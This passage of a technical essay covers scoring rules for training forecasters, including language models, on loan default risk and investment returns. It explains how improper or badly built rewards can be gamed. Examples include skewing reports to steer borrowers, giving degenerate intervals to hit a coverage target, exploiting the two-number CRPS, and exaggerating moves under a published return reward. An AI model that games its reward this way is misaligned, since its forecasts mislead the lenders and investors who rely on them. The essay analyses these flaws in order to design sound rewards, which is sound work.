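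Approved loans have a related problem, because the lender bases the interest rate on the PD, and the rate affects repayment. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, calls forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative. A model can then score well either by learning what borrowers will do or by steering them towards outcomes that are easier to forecast. Since the safest borrowers are the easiest to forecast, a Brier reward favors a low PD that leads to a low interest rate.

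Oesterheld and colleagues simulate the incentive with a straight line. If the model reports q, the true PD becomes

p* + α(q − p*),

where p* is the one report that comes true and α is the rise in the true PD for each point added to the report. Minimizing the expected Brier score gives a best report of

p* − α(1 − 2p*) / (2(1 − 2α)),

or zero if this is negative, for α below one-half. The table uses a p* of 5% and adds the best report under the log score, found numerically.

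| α | Best Brier report | True PD that results | Best log report | True PD that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Even a weak effect on borrowers can halve the best-scoring report under the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues' general bound explains why low PDs are affected most: the error in the best-scoring Brier report is at most α times the report's distance from 50%. The log score does better because it penalizes low reports more heavily when borrowers default. Oesterheld and colleagues also designed scores that keep reports nearly honest, but these penalize the same error far more at some PDs than at others. A model trained on one of them may therefore forecast badly where the penalty is small.

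The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests a simpler remedy, forecasting default for a given interest rate. The lender can put the proposed rate and credit limit in the loan file so that the model's forecast includes their effect. The survey points out that borrowers may also change their behavior to look safer in the model's forecasts, which is harder to fix.

This doesn't remove the incentive if the lender asks for PDs at several interest rates and then uses them to choose the rate. Suppose a borrower's PD is 4% at 8% interest and 6% at 12% interest. The expected Brier penalties are 0.0384 and 0.0564, so the model can lower its expected penalty by exaggerating the risk at 12% so that the lender chooses 8%. Lenders have also charged risky borrowers more in the past, so a model trained on that data may attribute those borrowers' extra risk to the rate. Varying some rates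 at random, and weighting the scores as for random approvals, addresses both problems.

### Separating the forecast from the decision

If a loan's approval and pricing don't depend on the model's report, the report can't affect whether it is scored or influence the borrower. The lender can train each new version of the model on loans that an earlier version, or its existing scorecard, approved and priced. It then scores every report on those loans, including reports that would have led to a refusal. If the earlier system approved a given file with probability π, the new model's expected reward for that file is π times the expected score, so the honest report is still best. Using one model to forecast and another to decide isn't enough if the second refuses every loan with a reported default probability above 5% and the first trains on the results.

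The interest rates on those past loans still reflect the earlier version's PDs, so the lender must repeat the process. With an α of 0.2 and a p* of 5%, an initial reported PD of 1% leads to a true PD of 4.2%. The next version learns to report 4.2%, which leads to a true PD of 4.84%, and the version after that leads to 4.97%. Each round takes at least a year because the lender has to wait for one-year outcomes.

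Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which such retraining converges, chiefly that the forecasts don't affect the outcomes too strongly. Forecasts for a struggling company may not meet these conditions. *The financial health of a company and the risk of its default* (2023) describes a vicious circle in which a higher PD raises the interest rate, and the higher interest cost raises the PD again. If the rate and the PD never converge, no rate both satisfies the lender and lets the company survive.

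Retraining alone does not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Each version of the model learns from the loans that the previous version approved, so a group that the first version wrongly refused can stay refused indefinitely. The lender still needs to approve some applicants at random, and it can keep some of those loans out of training as a test sample like Monedo's.

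## Scoring quantiles, intervals and whole distributions of returns

An investor needs to know how far a return could fall as well as its average. If a share's monthly return averages 0.5% with a standard deviation of 5%, forecasting the average gives an expected squared error of 25 squared percentage points, and forecasting zero gives 25.25. Knowing the average removes only about 1% of the error, and the rest comes from random variation in returns.

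The spread of returns is more useful than the average. A share with the same average return but a standard deviation of 10% loses more than 10% in about one month in 7, compared with one month in 56 for the less volatile share. Volatility also tends to persist, so recent returns are a better guide to next month's spread than to its average. A model that outputs only an average return gives no information about the spread.

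All the scores in this section are penalties, so lower is better, and the training reward is the negative of the score.

### Point forecasts and quantiles

Even a single-number forecast needs a score that matches the quantity being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile daily asset value and compared three forecasters. The statistician reported the true average for each day, the optimist always reported 5 and the pessimist always reported 0.05. The statistician did best by a wide margin under squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist did best when the error was divided by the forecast.

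The rankings differ because each score is optimized by reporting a different feature of the distribution. Reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error. In this simulation, the median was less than half the mean. Absolute error fails for PDs because the median outcome is 0 for any PD below 50%, so reporting 0 minimizes the expected error. A feature is elicitable if some score makes it the unique best report.

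Quantiles are elicitable too. The 5% quantile of a return is the value that it has a 5% chance of falling below. For a quantile at level α, a report q and a return y, the quantile loss, often called the pinball loss, is

α(y − q) if y is above q,

(1 − α)(q − y) if y is below q.

At the 5% level, each point by which the return falls below the report costs 0.95, and each point by which it exceeds the report costs 0.05. Raising q slightly changes the average loss at a rate of

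(1 − α) × P(y < q) − α × P(y > q) = P(y < q) − α.

This is zero when the probability of a return below q is α, so the honest quantile has the lowest expected loss. For the calmer share, the 5% quantile is −7.7%. Reporting it gives a loss of 0.05 × 9.7 ≈ 0.49 after a return of 2%, and 0.95 × 2.3 ≈ 2.2 after a return of −10%.

### Intervals

A central 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, or from −7.7% to 8.7% for the calmer share. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For a lower end l and an upper end u, the score of a 90% interval is

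(u − l) + 20 × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The factor is 2/α, where α is now the probability left outside the interval, here 10%. The score is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, so the best report is again the pair of true quantiles.

The table compares three intervals for the calmer share, all centered on the true average of 0.5%.

| Interval | Width | Coverage | Average penalty for misses | Expected score |
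|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16.4 | 90% | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Half as wide | 8.2 | 59% | 23.1 | 31.3 |
| Twice as wide | 32.9 | 99.9% | 0.03 | 32.9 |

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Halving or doubling the width raises the expected score by more than half. Errors this large are also quick to detect, since the test used earlier for PDs would need about 46 independent months to tell the honest interval from one half as wide. Centering the honest interval on zero instead of 0.5% would raise the expected score by only 0.1.

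Coverage on its own is a bad reward. If the model gets a reward of 1 whenever its interval contains the return, its best answer is an interval from −100% to 1,000% every time. Rewarding it for coverage close to 90% doesn't help much, because the model can give that wide interval nine times in ten and one that is very unlikely to contain the return, such as 900% to 901%, the tenth time. Its coverage is then 90%, but its forecasts contain no information about any share.

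Adding a reward for narrow intervals doesn't necessarily fix this. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process with changing volatility, using three methods that all achieved almost exactly 95% coverage.

| Method | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| True quantiles for each forecast | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 3.79 | 10.64 |

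The last method reduces its average width by shrinking its interval to a single point when volatility is highest. This makes the interval least useful when an investor needs it most, but a reward based on coverage and average width would still score the method higher than the true quantiles.

### Whole distributions

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a complete distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the return is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the actual return is at most z and 0 otherwise. Then

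CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

For each threshold z, the term inside the integral is the Brier score for the forecast that the return will be at most z. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, so it inherits their propriety. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* traces it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, and it can be written as

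CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. A forecast that puts all its probability on one number has no spread, and its CRPS is simply the absolute error. The score is in the same unit as the return, and a forecast earns some credit for giving high probability to values near the outcome.

The log density score extends the logarithmic score to returns. The penalty is −ln f(y), where y is the actual return and f is the forecast's density, the height of its probability curve. Density at nearby values earns no credit. Both scores elicit the whole distribution, but they penalize errors differently. For the calmer share, normal forecasts that each contain one error have these expected penalties relative to the true distribution.

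| Error | Added CRPS | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 0% instead of 0.5% | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of 2.5% instead of 5% | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Standard deviation of 10% instead of 5% | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 2.82, so missing the average entirely raises the score by only 0.5%. The CRPS penalizes a doubled standard deviation twice as much as a halved one, while the log score penalizes the halved one about two and a half times as much as the doubled one. Underestimating risk usually harms an investor more than overestimating it, which is an argument for the log score.

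The argument against the log score is that it is sensitive to extreme months. If the model reports a normal distribution with the right average and spread, a return five standard deviations below the average adds 12.5 to the log penalty, and one ten standard deviations below adds 50. The CRPS for the same returns is about 22 and 47, because it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the crash, while the log penalty grows with its square. A model can limit the log penalty by reporting a distribution with fatter tails, which is often more realistic for returns, but a few crash months could still dominate training.

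Gneiting and Raftery found a similar difference in 16,015 weather forecasts of air pressure. The forecasts' spread was too small, with typical errors about 1.55 times as large as the forecasts implied, so they multiplied every spread by a constant and looked for the constant with the best average score. The average CRPS was best at 1.62 and the average log score at 2.41, because a few forecasts with very small spreads got very large log penalties. They also tried two improper rewards that may seem natural, the density without the logarithm and the probability given to values within one unit of the outcome. These were highest when the spread was shrunk almost to nothing, with constants of 0.05 and 0.02. A model trained to maximize either reward on returns would learn to report near-certainty.

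The log density score has another weakness that the CRPS doesn't share. A model can exploit it when some exact values recur. For example, a thinly traded bond may return exactly 0% in many months because its quoted price doesn't change. A model can earn an almost unlimited reward in those months by putting a very narrow, tall peak in its forecast density at zero.

### How a language model can state a distribution

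A language model can't easily write out a continuous curve. The simplest alternative is to ask for quantiles, say at 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, and add up their pinball losses. Gneiting and Raftery show that this sum is proper, and with many levels it approximates the CRPS. The model could also divide the possible returns into bins and give each bin a probability.

A third format is a list of possible returns, for which the choice of formula matters. Weather forecasters often use a "fair" CRPS, which corrects for having only a few draws from the forecast. For a list of two numbers, it averages their distances from the outcome and subtracts half the distance between them. This works if the program draws the numbers independently. But if a model writes both numbers in one answer, it can choose −100% and 1,000%. The penalty is then zero for any return between them, which is lower than an honest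 forecaster can expect. The ordinary CRPS avoids this by treating the list as the whole forecast distribution, so it penalizes a wide gap between the two numbers.

Whatever the forecast format, training should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, as with PDs. Turtel and colleagues point out that a penalty for moving away from the original model makes training trade forecast quality against closeness to that model. If the original model's intervals are too narrow, the penalty will tend to keep them narrow.

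### Coverage tests and value at risk

Banks have long tested one quantile of their trading results, the 99% value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

Kupiec's 1995 test checks whether the number of exceptions fits the stated probability. With x exceptions in n days and a stated probability of p, it compares the likelihood of the record at the observed rate with its likelihood at p:

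2 ln [ (x/n)ˣ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ / (pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ) ].

If the model is right, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 fails at the 5% level. Over 250 days with p at 1%, six exceptions give 3.6 and pass, while seven give 5.5 and fail. Zero exceptions give 5.0 and also fail, because the VaR is probably too high.

Christoffersen's 1998 test adds a check for clustering. It uses another likelihood ratio to compare how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. For a model with five exceptions in 250 days, Kupiec's statistic is 2.0 whatever their dates. The clustering statistic is 0.2 if no two exceptions fall on neighboring days, but 31 if all five fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year. In the second case, the model's VaR failed to rise when markets became more volatile.

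These tests are still too weak to serve as a reward. If the forecaster with unlimited and impossible intervals picks the impossible ones at random, its misses have the right frequency and don't cluster, so it passes both tests as often as an honest forecaster.

The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses a simpler method, counting the days in the past 250 trading days when a bank's loss exceeded its one-day 99% VaR. Up to four of these exceptions put the bank's model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier on the bank's capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, between 1.70 and 1.92 in the amber zone and 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

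The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these zones. The table shows how often a model would fall in each zone if exceptions were independent.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

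An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of a false alarm, while a model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate stays out of the amber and red zones 44% of the time. The Committee chose three zones because no single limit keeps both kinds of error low. The higher multipliers are meant to bring an inaccurate VaR back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for a normal distribution the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times as far from zero as the 98% quantile. Multiplying the base multiplier of 1.5 by 1.13 gives 1.70.

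The count ignores the size of each loss, so a portfolio that loses slightly more than its VaR on three days ends up in the same zone as one that loses ten times its VaR just as often. Like a one-sided test of PDs, the count also never penalizes a forecast for being too cautious. The pinball loss at the 1% level corrects both faults.

### Why expected shortfall needs a partner

Expected shortfall is the average return in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 2.5% of cases. For the calmer share, the 2.5% quantile is a return of −9.3%, and the expected shortfall is −11.2%. The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases requirements on expected shortfall, although the bank-wide backtest uses VaR.

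No score can elicit expected shortfall alone. Gneiting proves this using a condition that Osband found in 1985, and a small example is enough to see the problem. Take the average of the worst 10% of cases for two investments:

- Investment A always returns −10%, so its expected shortfall is −10%.
- Investment B returns −20% with a probability of 5% and 0% otherwise. Its worst 10% of cases are half −20% and half 0%, so its expected shortfall is also −10%.

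If a score made −10% the best report for each investment, −10% would also be the best report when a coin toss chooses between them, because the expected score of any report is then the average of its expected scores for A and B. But the combined investment returns −20% with a probability of 2.5%, −10% with a probability of 50% and 0% otherwise. A quarter of its worst 10% of cases are −20% and the rest are −10%, so the true expected shortfall is −12.5%, not the −10% that the score would reward.

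Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the problem disappears if the forecaster also reports VaR. Variance behaves in the same way, since it isn't elicitable alone but is elicitable together with the mean. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of suitable scores. For a reported quantile v at level α and a reported expected shortfall e, both written as returns, one of them is

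(1{y ≤ v} − α)(v − y) + exp(e) × [e − v + 1{y ≤ v}(v − y)/α] − exp(e).

The first term is the pinball loss for v. For a fixed v, the average of the remaining terms is lowest when

e = v − (average amount by which returns fall below v, counting other returns as zero) / α.

If v is the true quantile, this is the expected shortfall. The score needs the quantile because e alone doesn't determine where the worst cases begin.

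The unit of returns matters when this formula is used as a reward. With returns in fractions, the factor exp(e) for the calmer share is exp(−0.112), or about 0.9. With returns in percentage points, it is exp(−11.2), or about 0.00001. The score is still proper, but an error in the expected shortfall then barely changes the reward, so a model would learn little about expected shortfall.

Fissler and colleagues also recommend using the joint score to compare a bank's model with a standard one, rather than testing the bank's model alone. They simulated 250 days of returns whose average changed every day. One model used each day's average, and the other used only the long-run distribution. The second model passed traditional tests because its long-run number of exceptions was correct, but comparing scores shows that the first model is better. A supervisor could go further and require a bank to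 show that its model beats the standard one, as drug companies must do in some clinical trials.

### Scoring only the crashes

Investors care most about crashes, but if a model is trained or tested only on the months when crashes happened, always predicting a crash is a winning strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains this problem. The press judged economists in a similar way after the 2008 financial crisis, when it celebrated those who had predicted the crisis.

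Their simulation compares three forecasters of a number that follows a standard normal distribution. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part of the number, which accounts for a third of its variance. The unconditional forecaster always reports the standard normal distribution. The extremist has the same information as the ideal forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The first two columns of results give the ordinary CRPS, and the last column gives a weighted version.

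| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When only the highest outcomes are scored, the deliberately biased forecaster beats the ideal one. Gneiting and Ranjan showed that, in general, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then the true density multiplied by the weight. If a training program scored forecasts for the calmer share only in months with a return below −10%, the model would get the most reward by forecasting such a return with certainty every month, although its true probability is 1.8%.

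The problem is worst when little of the outcome is predictable, as with returns. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster ranked first again once the signal was strong enough, even when only extreme outcomes were scored.

The remedy is to weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Setting w(z) to 1 for thresholds below −10% and 0 above focuses the score on crashes. The score then adds up the Brier scores for forecasts that the return will be at most −10%, at most −11% and so on. Months without a crash still count, because the score penalizes a model that gave a crash a high probability in those months. But two forecasts that differ only above −10% get the same score. A weight that declines smoothly to a small positive number keeps the score strictly proper.

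Choosing cases by their forecasts is also safe. A fund could compare forecasts with results for all the months in which the model gave a crash at least a 10% chance, whether or not one happened.

A weighted score gives crashes more weight but adds no evidence about them. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one and found that tests using weighted scores often detected the better forecast less reliably than tests using the ordinary log score. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the theoretically most powerful test compares their likelihoods, which is almost what the log score does. I would therefore train on an unweighted score and add a weighted term only if the resulting model forecasts large losses badly.

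### What language models can do so far

Researchers have tested language models' intervals on many quantities, but the closest studies don't cover investment returns. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles published before the answers were known.

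None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had 61.5%. If the errors were normal and the intervals well centered, the intervals would be about a quarter too narrow at 79% coverage and little more than half the correct width at 61.5%. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so this overconfidence may have lessened.

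Higher coverage didn't always mean a better interval score. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of outcomes, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4, but had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed 32% of outcomes. More reasoning usually helped, raising the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, although GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. All the models tended to give wider intervals where their central estimates were worse, so interval width partly reflected how hard a question was.

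The answers ranged from fractions to very large numbers, so Qin and Andriushchenko computed the interval score on a logarithmic scale. Returns can be negative, so an investor would need to use the logarithm of one plus the return, which is defined for any loss smaller than 100%.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses conformal prediction to widen overconfident intervals without retraining the model. The method measures how far past outcomes fell outside the model's intervals, counting outcomes inside an interval as negative distances. With 99 past cases, it extends both ends of every new interval by the 90th smallest distance. New outcomes then fall inside at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the original intervals were, provided that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Returns break this condition when volatility changes, so a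 correction based on calm years would leave intervals too narrow in a crisis. The correction also extends every share's interval by the same amount, so it doesn't help separate risky shares from safe ones, which training could help to do.

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, did train a language model on a CRPS reward, though for a very different quantity. Their model, GPT-OSS-20B, read two versions of a program for graphics chips and forecast how much faster one would run than the other. It gave a probability to each of eight ranges of speedup, from much slower to much faster. The reward was 1 if the most likely range was correct, plus 1 minus a score for the whole distribution. For the CRPS version, the score was

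(1/7) × the sum over the first seven ranges of (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})²,

where F(k) is the forecast probability of range k or any slower one. The table shows how three rewards changed the model. Speedup recovered is how close a programmer would get to the fastest version by testing only the model's top choices.

| Reward | Speedup recovered (points) | Calibration error | Error of the single best guess |
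|---|---|---|---|
| Correct range only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct range and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct range and Brier score | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The Brier version reduced calibration error the most from its original 0.441, while adding the CRPS made little difference. Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to do better because it gives credit for near misses. The differences in speedup recovered are small given that the original model's result varied by almost 4 points between repeats.

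The scale of the rewards may explain part of the result. A model that is certain of a range adjacent to the correct one gets a CRPS penalty of only 1/7, compared with a Brier penalty of 1. The CRPS term was therefore weak relative to the bonus of 1 for the correct range. A larger weight on the CRPS term would have increased its influence and kept the reward proper, so this experiment is poor evidence against the CRPS.

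Training on the CRPS has worked better in weather forecasting, where it is a standard measure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, built a model that generates sets of possible weather outcomes much as a language model generates text. Training it directly on the fair CRPS improved its probability forecasts. Separately, training it using GRPO with task-specific rewards improved its forecasts of heatwaves on land and at sea.

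An investor could adapt Khan and colleagues' design by replacing the speedups with ranges of monthly returns. The investor should drop the bonus for the correct range, because the most likely range would be similar for almost every share. The larger difference is that luck affects monthly returns much more than program speeds, which vary so little between runs that one measurement is a good label.

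## A return reward that is not proper

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast share returns, but their reward favours a forecast other than the expected return. They gave the models a share from the S&P 500 index of large US companies, a past date and a period of 1 to 126 trading days. The models could look up prices, technical indicators, market rankings and about 2.1 million news articles, but only information available on that date. They forecast the return over the period as a single number.

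### Training and results

The training outcomes end on December 29, 2023, and the first test forecast is dated May 1, 2025. The trained models can't have memorized the test outcomes because they started from Qwen3, which came out two days before that test date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model's stated knowledge cutoff is unreliable and that only its release date is a firm limit.

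In the first stage of training, a teacher model that had access to the actual returns wrote 4,420 example investigations for the student to imitate. The researchers removed 789 of them for using future information or reasoning badly. By design, this stage produces reasoning close to the outcome rationalization that Xu and colleagues warn about. Filtering can catch a leaked fact, but it's harder to detect that the teacher selected evidence to fit the returns. The second stage was reinforcement learning on realized returns, using a version of PPO.

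The table gives results on 396 test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The momentum rule is a simple baseline that follows past price trends. GLM-5.3 was the best of three leading models tested without this training.

| Forecaster | Right direction | Closeness in size when right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 60.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6 | 64.2 | 52.4 |
| 8-billion model, untrained | 65.1 | 36.8 | 24.0 |
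| 8-billion model, trained | 72.1 | 65.2 | 47.0 |
| 30-billion model, untrained | 67.9 | 40.3 | 27.4 |
| 30-billion model, trained | 78.3 | 69.8 | 54.7 |

Imitation alone brought the two models to 40.7 and 46.3. GLM-5.3 may have had an unfair advantage, because it came out in August 2026, when almost all the outcomes from the first two of the three test periods were known. Its scores imply an average of about 64 in those periods and 28 in the last. Guo and colleagues count this decline as a weakness of existing models, but some of it may come from GLM-5.3 having been trained on events from the earlier periods. If so, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's lead is larger than it looks.

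### What the reward pays for

For a forecast p and an actual return y, the reward is

2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|) if p and y have the same sign,

0 otherwise.

When the return is 5%, a forecast of 3% earns a reward of 0.75, a forecast of 0.5% earns 0.18, and forecasts of −1% and zero earn nothing. The model therefore loses nothing by guessing a direction instead of forecasting zero.

Suppose a share rises 5% with probability 0.51 and falls 5% with probability 0.49. Its average return is 0.51 × 5 − 0.49 × 5, or 0.1%. The table compares the reward to squared error, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true average.

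| Forecast | Expected reward | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25.00 |
| +0.1% | 0.02 | 24.99 |
| +1% | 0.17 | 25.80 |
| +5% | 0.51 | 49.00 |
| −5% | 0.49 | 51.00 |

A forecast of +5% earns about 25 times as much reward as the honest average. A forecast of −5% earns almost as much as +5%, although it has the wrong sign. For this share, forecasting a large move increases the reward far more than getting the direction right.

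The forecast that maximizes the expected reward is not always the median, although +5% is also the median return in this example. For the calmer share of the previous section, with normally distributed monthly returns averaging 0.5% and a standard deviation of 5%, the mean and median are both 0.5%. Forecasting 0.5% earns an average reward of 0.17, while the best forecast, about 4%, earns 0.36. If the average return were zero, the best forecast would be about +3.8% or −3.8%, with both earning the same average reward. A tiny change in the average return would then flip the best forecast from a large gain to a large loss, which would be dangerous for an investor who bets more when the forecast is larger.

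The formula equals 1 minus half the symmetric percentage error, a common measure in forecasting. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that this error is less symmetric than its name suggests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, Tabataba and colleagues (2017) consider it significantly biased toward large forecasts. For example, if the return is 5%, a forecast of 9% earns 0.71 and a forecast of 1% earns 0.33, though both are off by four percentage points.

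Guo and colleagues cite Gneiting for their score, but Gneiting argues that a forecaster needs to know either the score or which feature of the distribution to report. A model asked only for a future return could reasonably give the average, and it would then receive a lower score for doing so.

*Trading-R1* (2025) also rewards direction and size together. It compares the strength of a trading decision with the size of the share's later return relative to the market. It penalizes decisions in the wrong direction and rewards a decision to hold when the relative return is small, so a model has some reason to be cautious.

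### Were the untrained forecasts too small?

Guo and colleagues conclude that existing models predict moves that are much too small. The median ratio of the forecast's size to the actual return's size was 0.14 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, 0.18 for the 30-billion-parameter model and between 0.37 and 0.44 for the three leading models. An honest forecaster reporting the average return should produce a low ratio, because large gains and losses mostly cancel in the average. A low ratio would be a fault if the models were instead trying to state the size of a typical move.

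The right size for the ratio depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain. If returns and honest forecasts of the average are both normally distributed around zero, the median ratio is the square root of R-squared. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an R-squared as low as 1%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.10, can be valuable to investors. A study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, as summarized by the investment firm Mirova, reached only about 0.33% to 0.40% for the monthly returns of single shares, or a ratio of about 0.06. Daily returns are even harder to forecast. In *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), the median R-squared for S&P 500 shares was negative under all four machine-learning methods, meaning that the forecasts did worse than the benchmark for a typical share.

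Shares also tend to rise over time, which raises the honest ratio somewhat. For the calmer share it is about 0.15, almost the same as the untrained 8-billion model's 0.14. The leading models' forecasts look too large by this standard, since a ratio of 0.44 would require an R-squared of 19%. Training raised the ratios to 0.79 and 0.86, which would be right for honest averages only if the models could explain 62% and 74% of the variation in returns. But these ratios are close to the one the reward encourages, which is about 1.1 for normally distributed returns with an average near zero.

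The finding that models are too optimistic has a similar problem, because counting predicted gains can't show whether they are. The untrained and leading models predicted gains in 69% to 76% of the tasks, while 51% of the returns were positive. But the calmer share rises in only 54% of months, and the honest forecast of its average return is still positive every month.

Comparing averages gives better evidence of optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked explicitly for the expected return. Its forecasts were too high, averaging 2.0%, compared with 1.12% for the returns that followed and 1.38% for the past returns it saw.

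### Tasks chosen by their outcomes

The second difficulty is how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if the evidence available on the forecast date supported the move that followed. The model never saw the outcome, but the outcome helped decide which tasks were in the sample. The researchers filtered both the training and test tasks this way, so the models trained mostly on tasks where the evidence pointed in the right direction.

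Such a filter can make even a worthless signal look accurate. If a coin toss picks the direction for each share and the researcher keeps only the cases where the share moved that way, the coin is right in every case that remains. The real filter was less extreme, since the momentum rule had the right direction in only 60% of the selected tasks. Still, 50% is no longer the natural benchmark for an accuracy of 78% on these tasks.

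The filter also makes honest forecasts look too small. In months when the calmer share rises, its average return is 4.2%, more than eight times the honest forecast of 0.5%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this effect for extreme events. The researchers could have avoided it by keeping tasks with strong evidence in either direction, regardless of the outcome.

Guo and colleagues also report scores for all 412 candidate tasks from the last test period, March to June 2026, of which only 130 had passed the filter. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

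| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 tasks | 282 rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-billion model, trained | 54.23 | 35.17 | 26.4 |
| Momentum rule | 42.48 | 28.33 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 26.55 | 21.0 |
| 8-billion model, trained | 46.52 | 25.91 | 16.4 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 36.17 | 25.25 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.09 | 19.27 | 15.2 |

The trained 30-billion model still leads, but by a smaller margin. The trained 8-billion model drops from second place to fourth, behind the momentum rule. On the rejected tasks, it does worse than every other forecaster except GLM-5.3. It may have learned to trust evidence that was right more often in its training sample than in the market.

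It's also unclear how much skill a score of 35 represents. A forecaster could know each share's volatility, toss a coin for the direction, and always state a move of three-quarters of a standard deviation. If returns were normal and averaged zero, it would score about 33. Real returns are less regular and volatility is uncertain, so its actual score would probably be lower. But the standard error of an average score would be about 2 points even if the 412 tasks were independent, and it is probably larger because they all come from the same four months. The 30-billion model's lead over the momentum rule is fairly encouraging, but it would be more convincing if the study had also compared the model with this coin-tossing forecaster.

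### The case for the study

Investors care about both the direction and the size of a move, so a forecast of 0.1% for every share would be little use to them. Hiding the outcomes from the models rules out the simplest kind of cheating. Guo and colleagues checked in two ways whether training had only taught the 8-billion-parameter model to state larger numbers.

In one test, they multiplied the untrained model's forecasts by the best constant for each period length. This raised its score from 24.0 to 34.2, still well below the trained model's 47.0. In the other test, they shuffled the trained model's forecasts among tasks with the same period length. This lowered its score to 28.3, so the trained forecasts contain information about individual tasks.

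Some of that information may be about volatility instead of direction. Closeness in size accounts for about 84% of the 8-billion model's improvement and 79% of the 30-billion model's. Past prices show which shares are volatile, so a model can learn the likely size of a move without learning its direction. The score is also a poor measure of forecasting skill, because forecasts shuffled to the wrong shares still scored better than the untrained model's real forecasts (24.0). The shuffled forecasts were right about direction only 51% of the time.

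The same doubt applies to an experiment on how the models used evidence. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 with its own search results and 31.2 with the trained model's. The trained model scored 44.6 with those same results. It could have gained the extra 13 points by interpreting the evidence better or by making larger forecasts.

### Rerunning the study with a proper score

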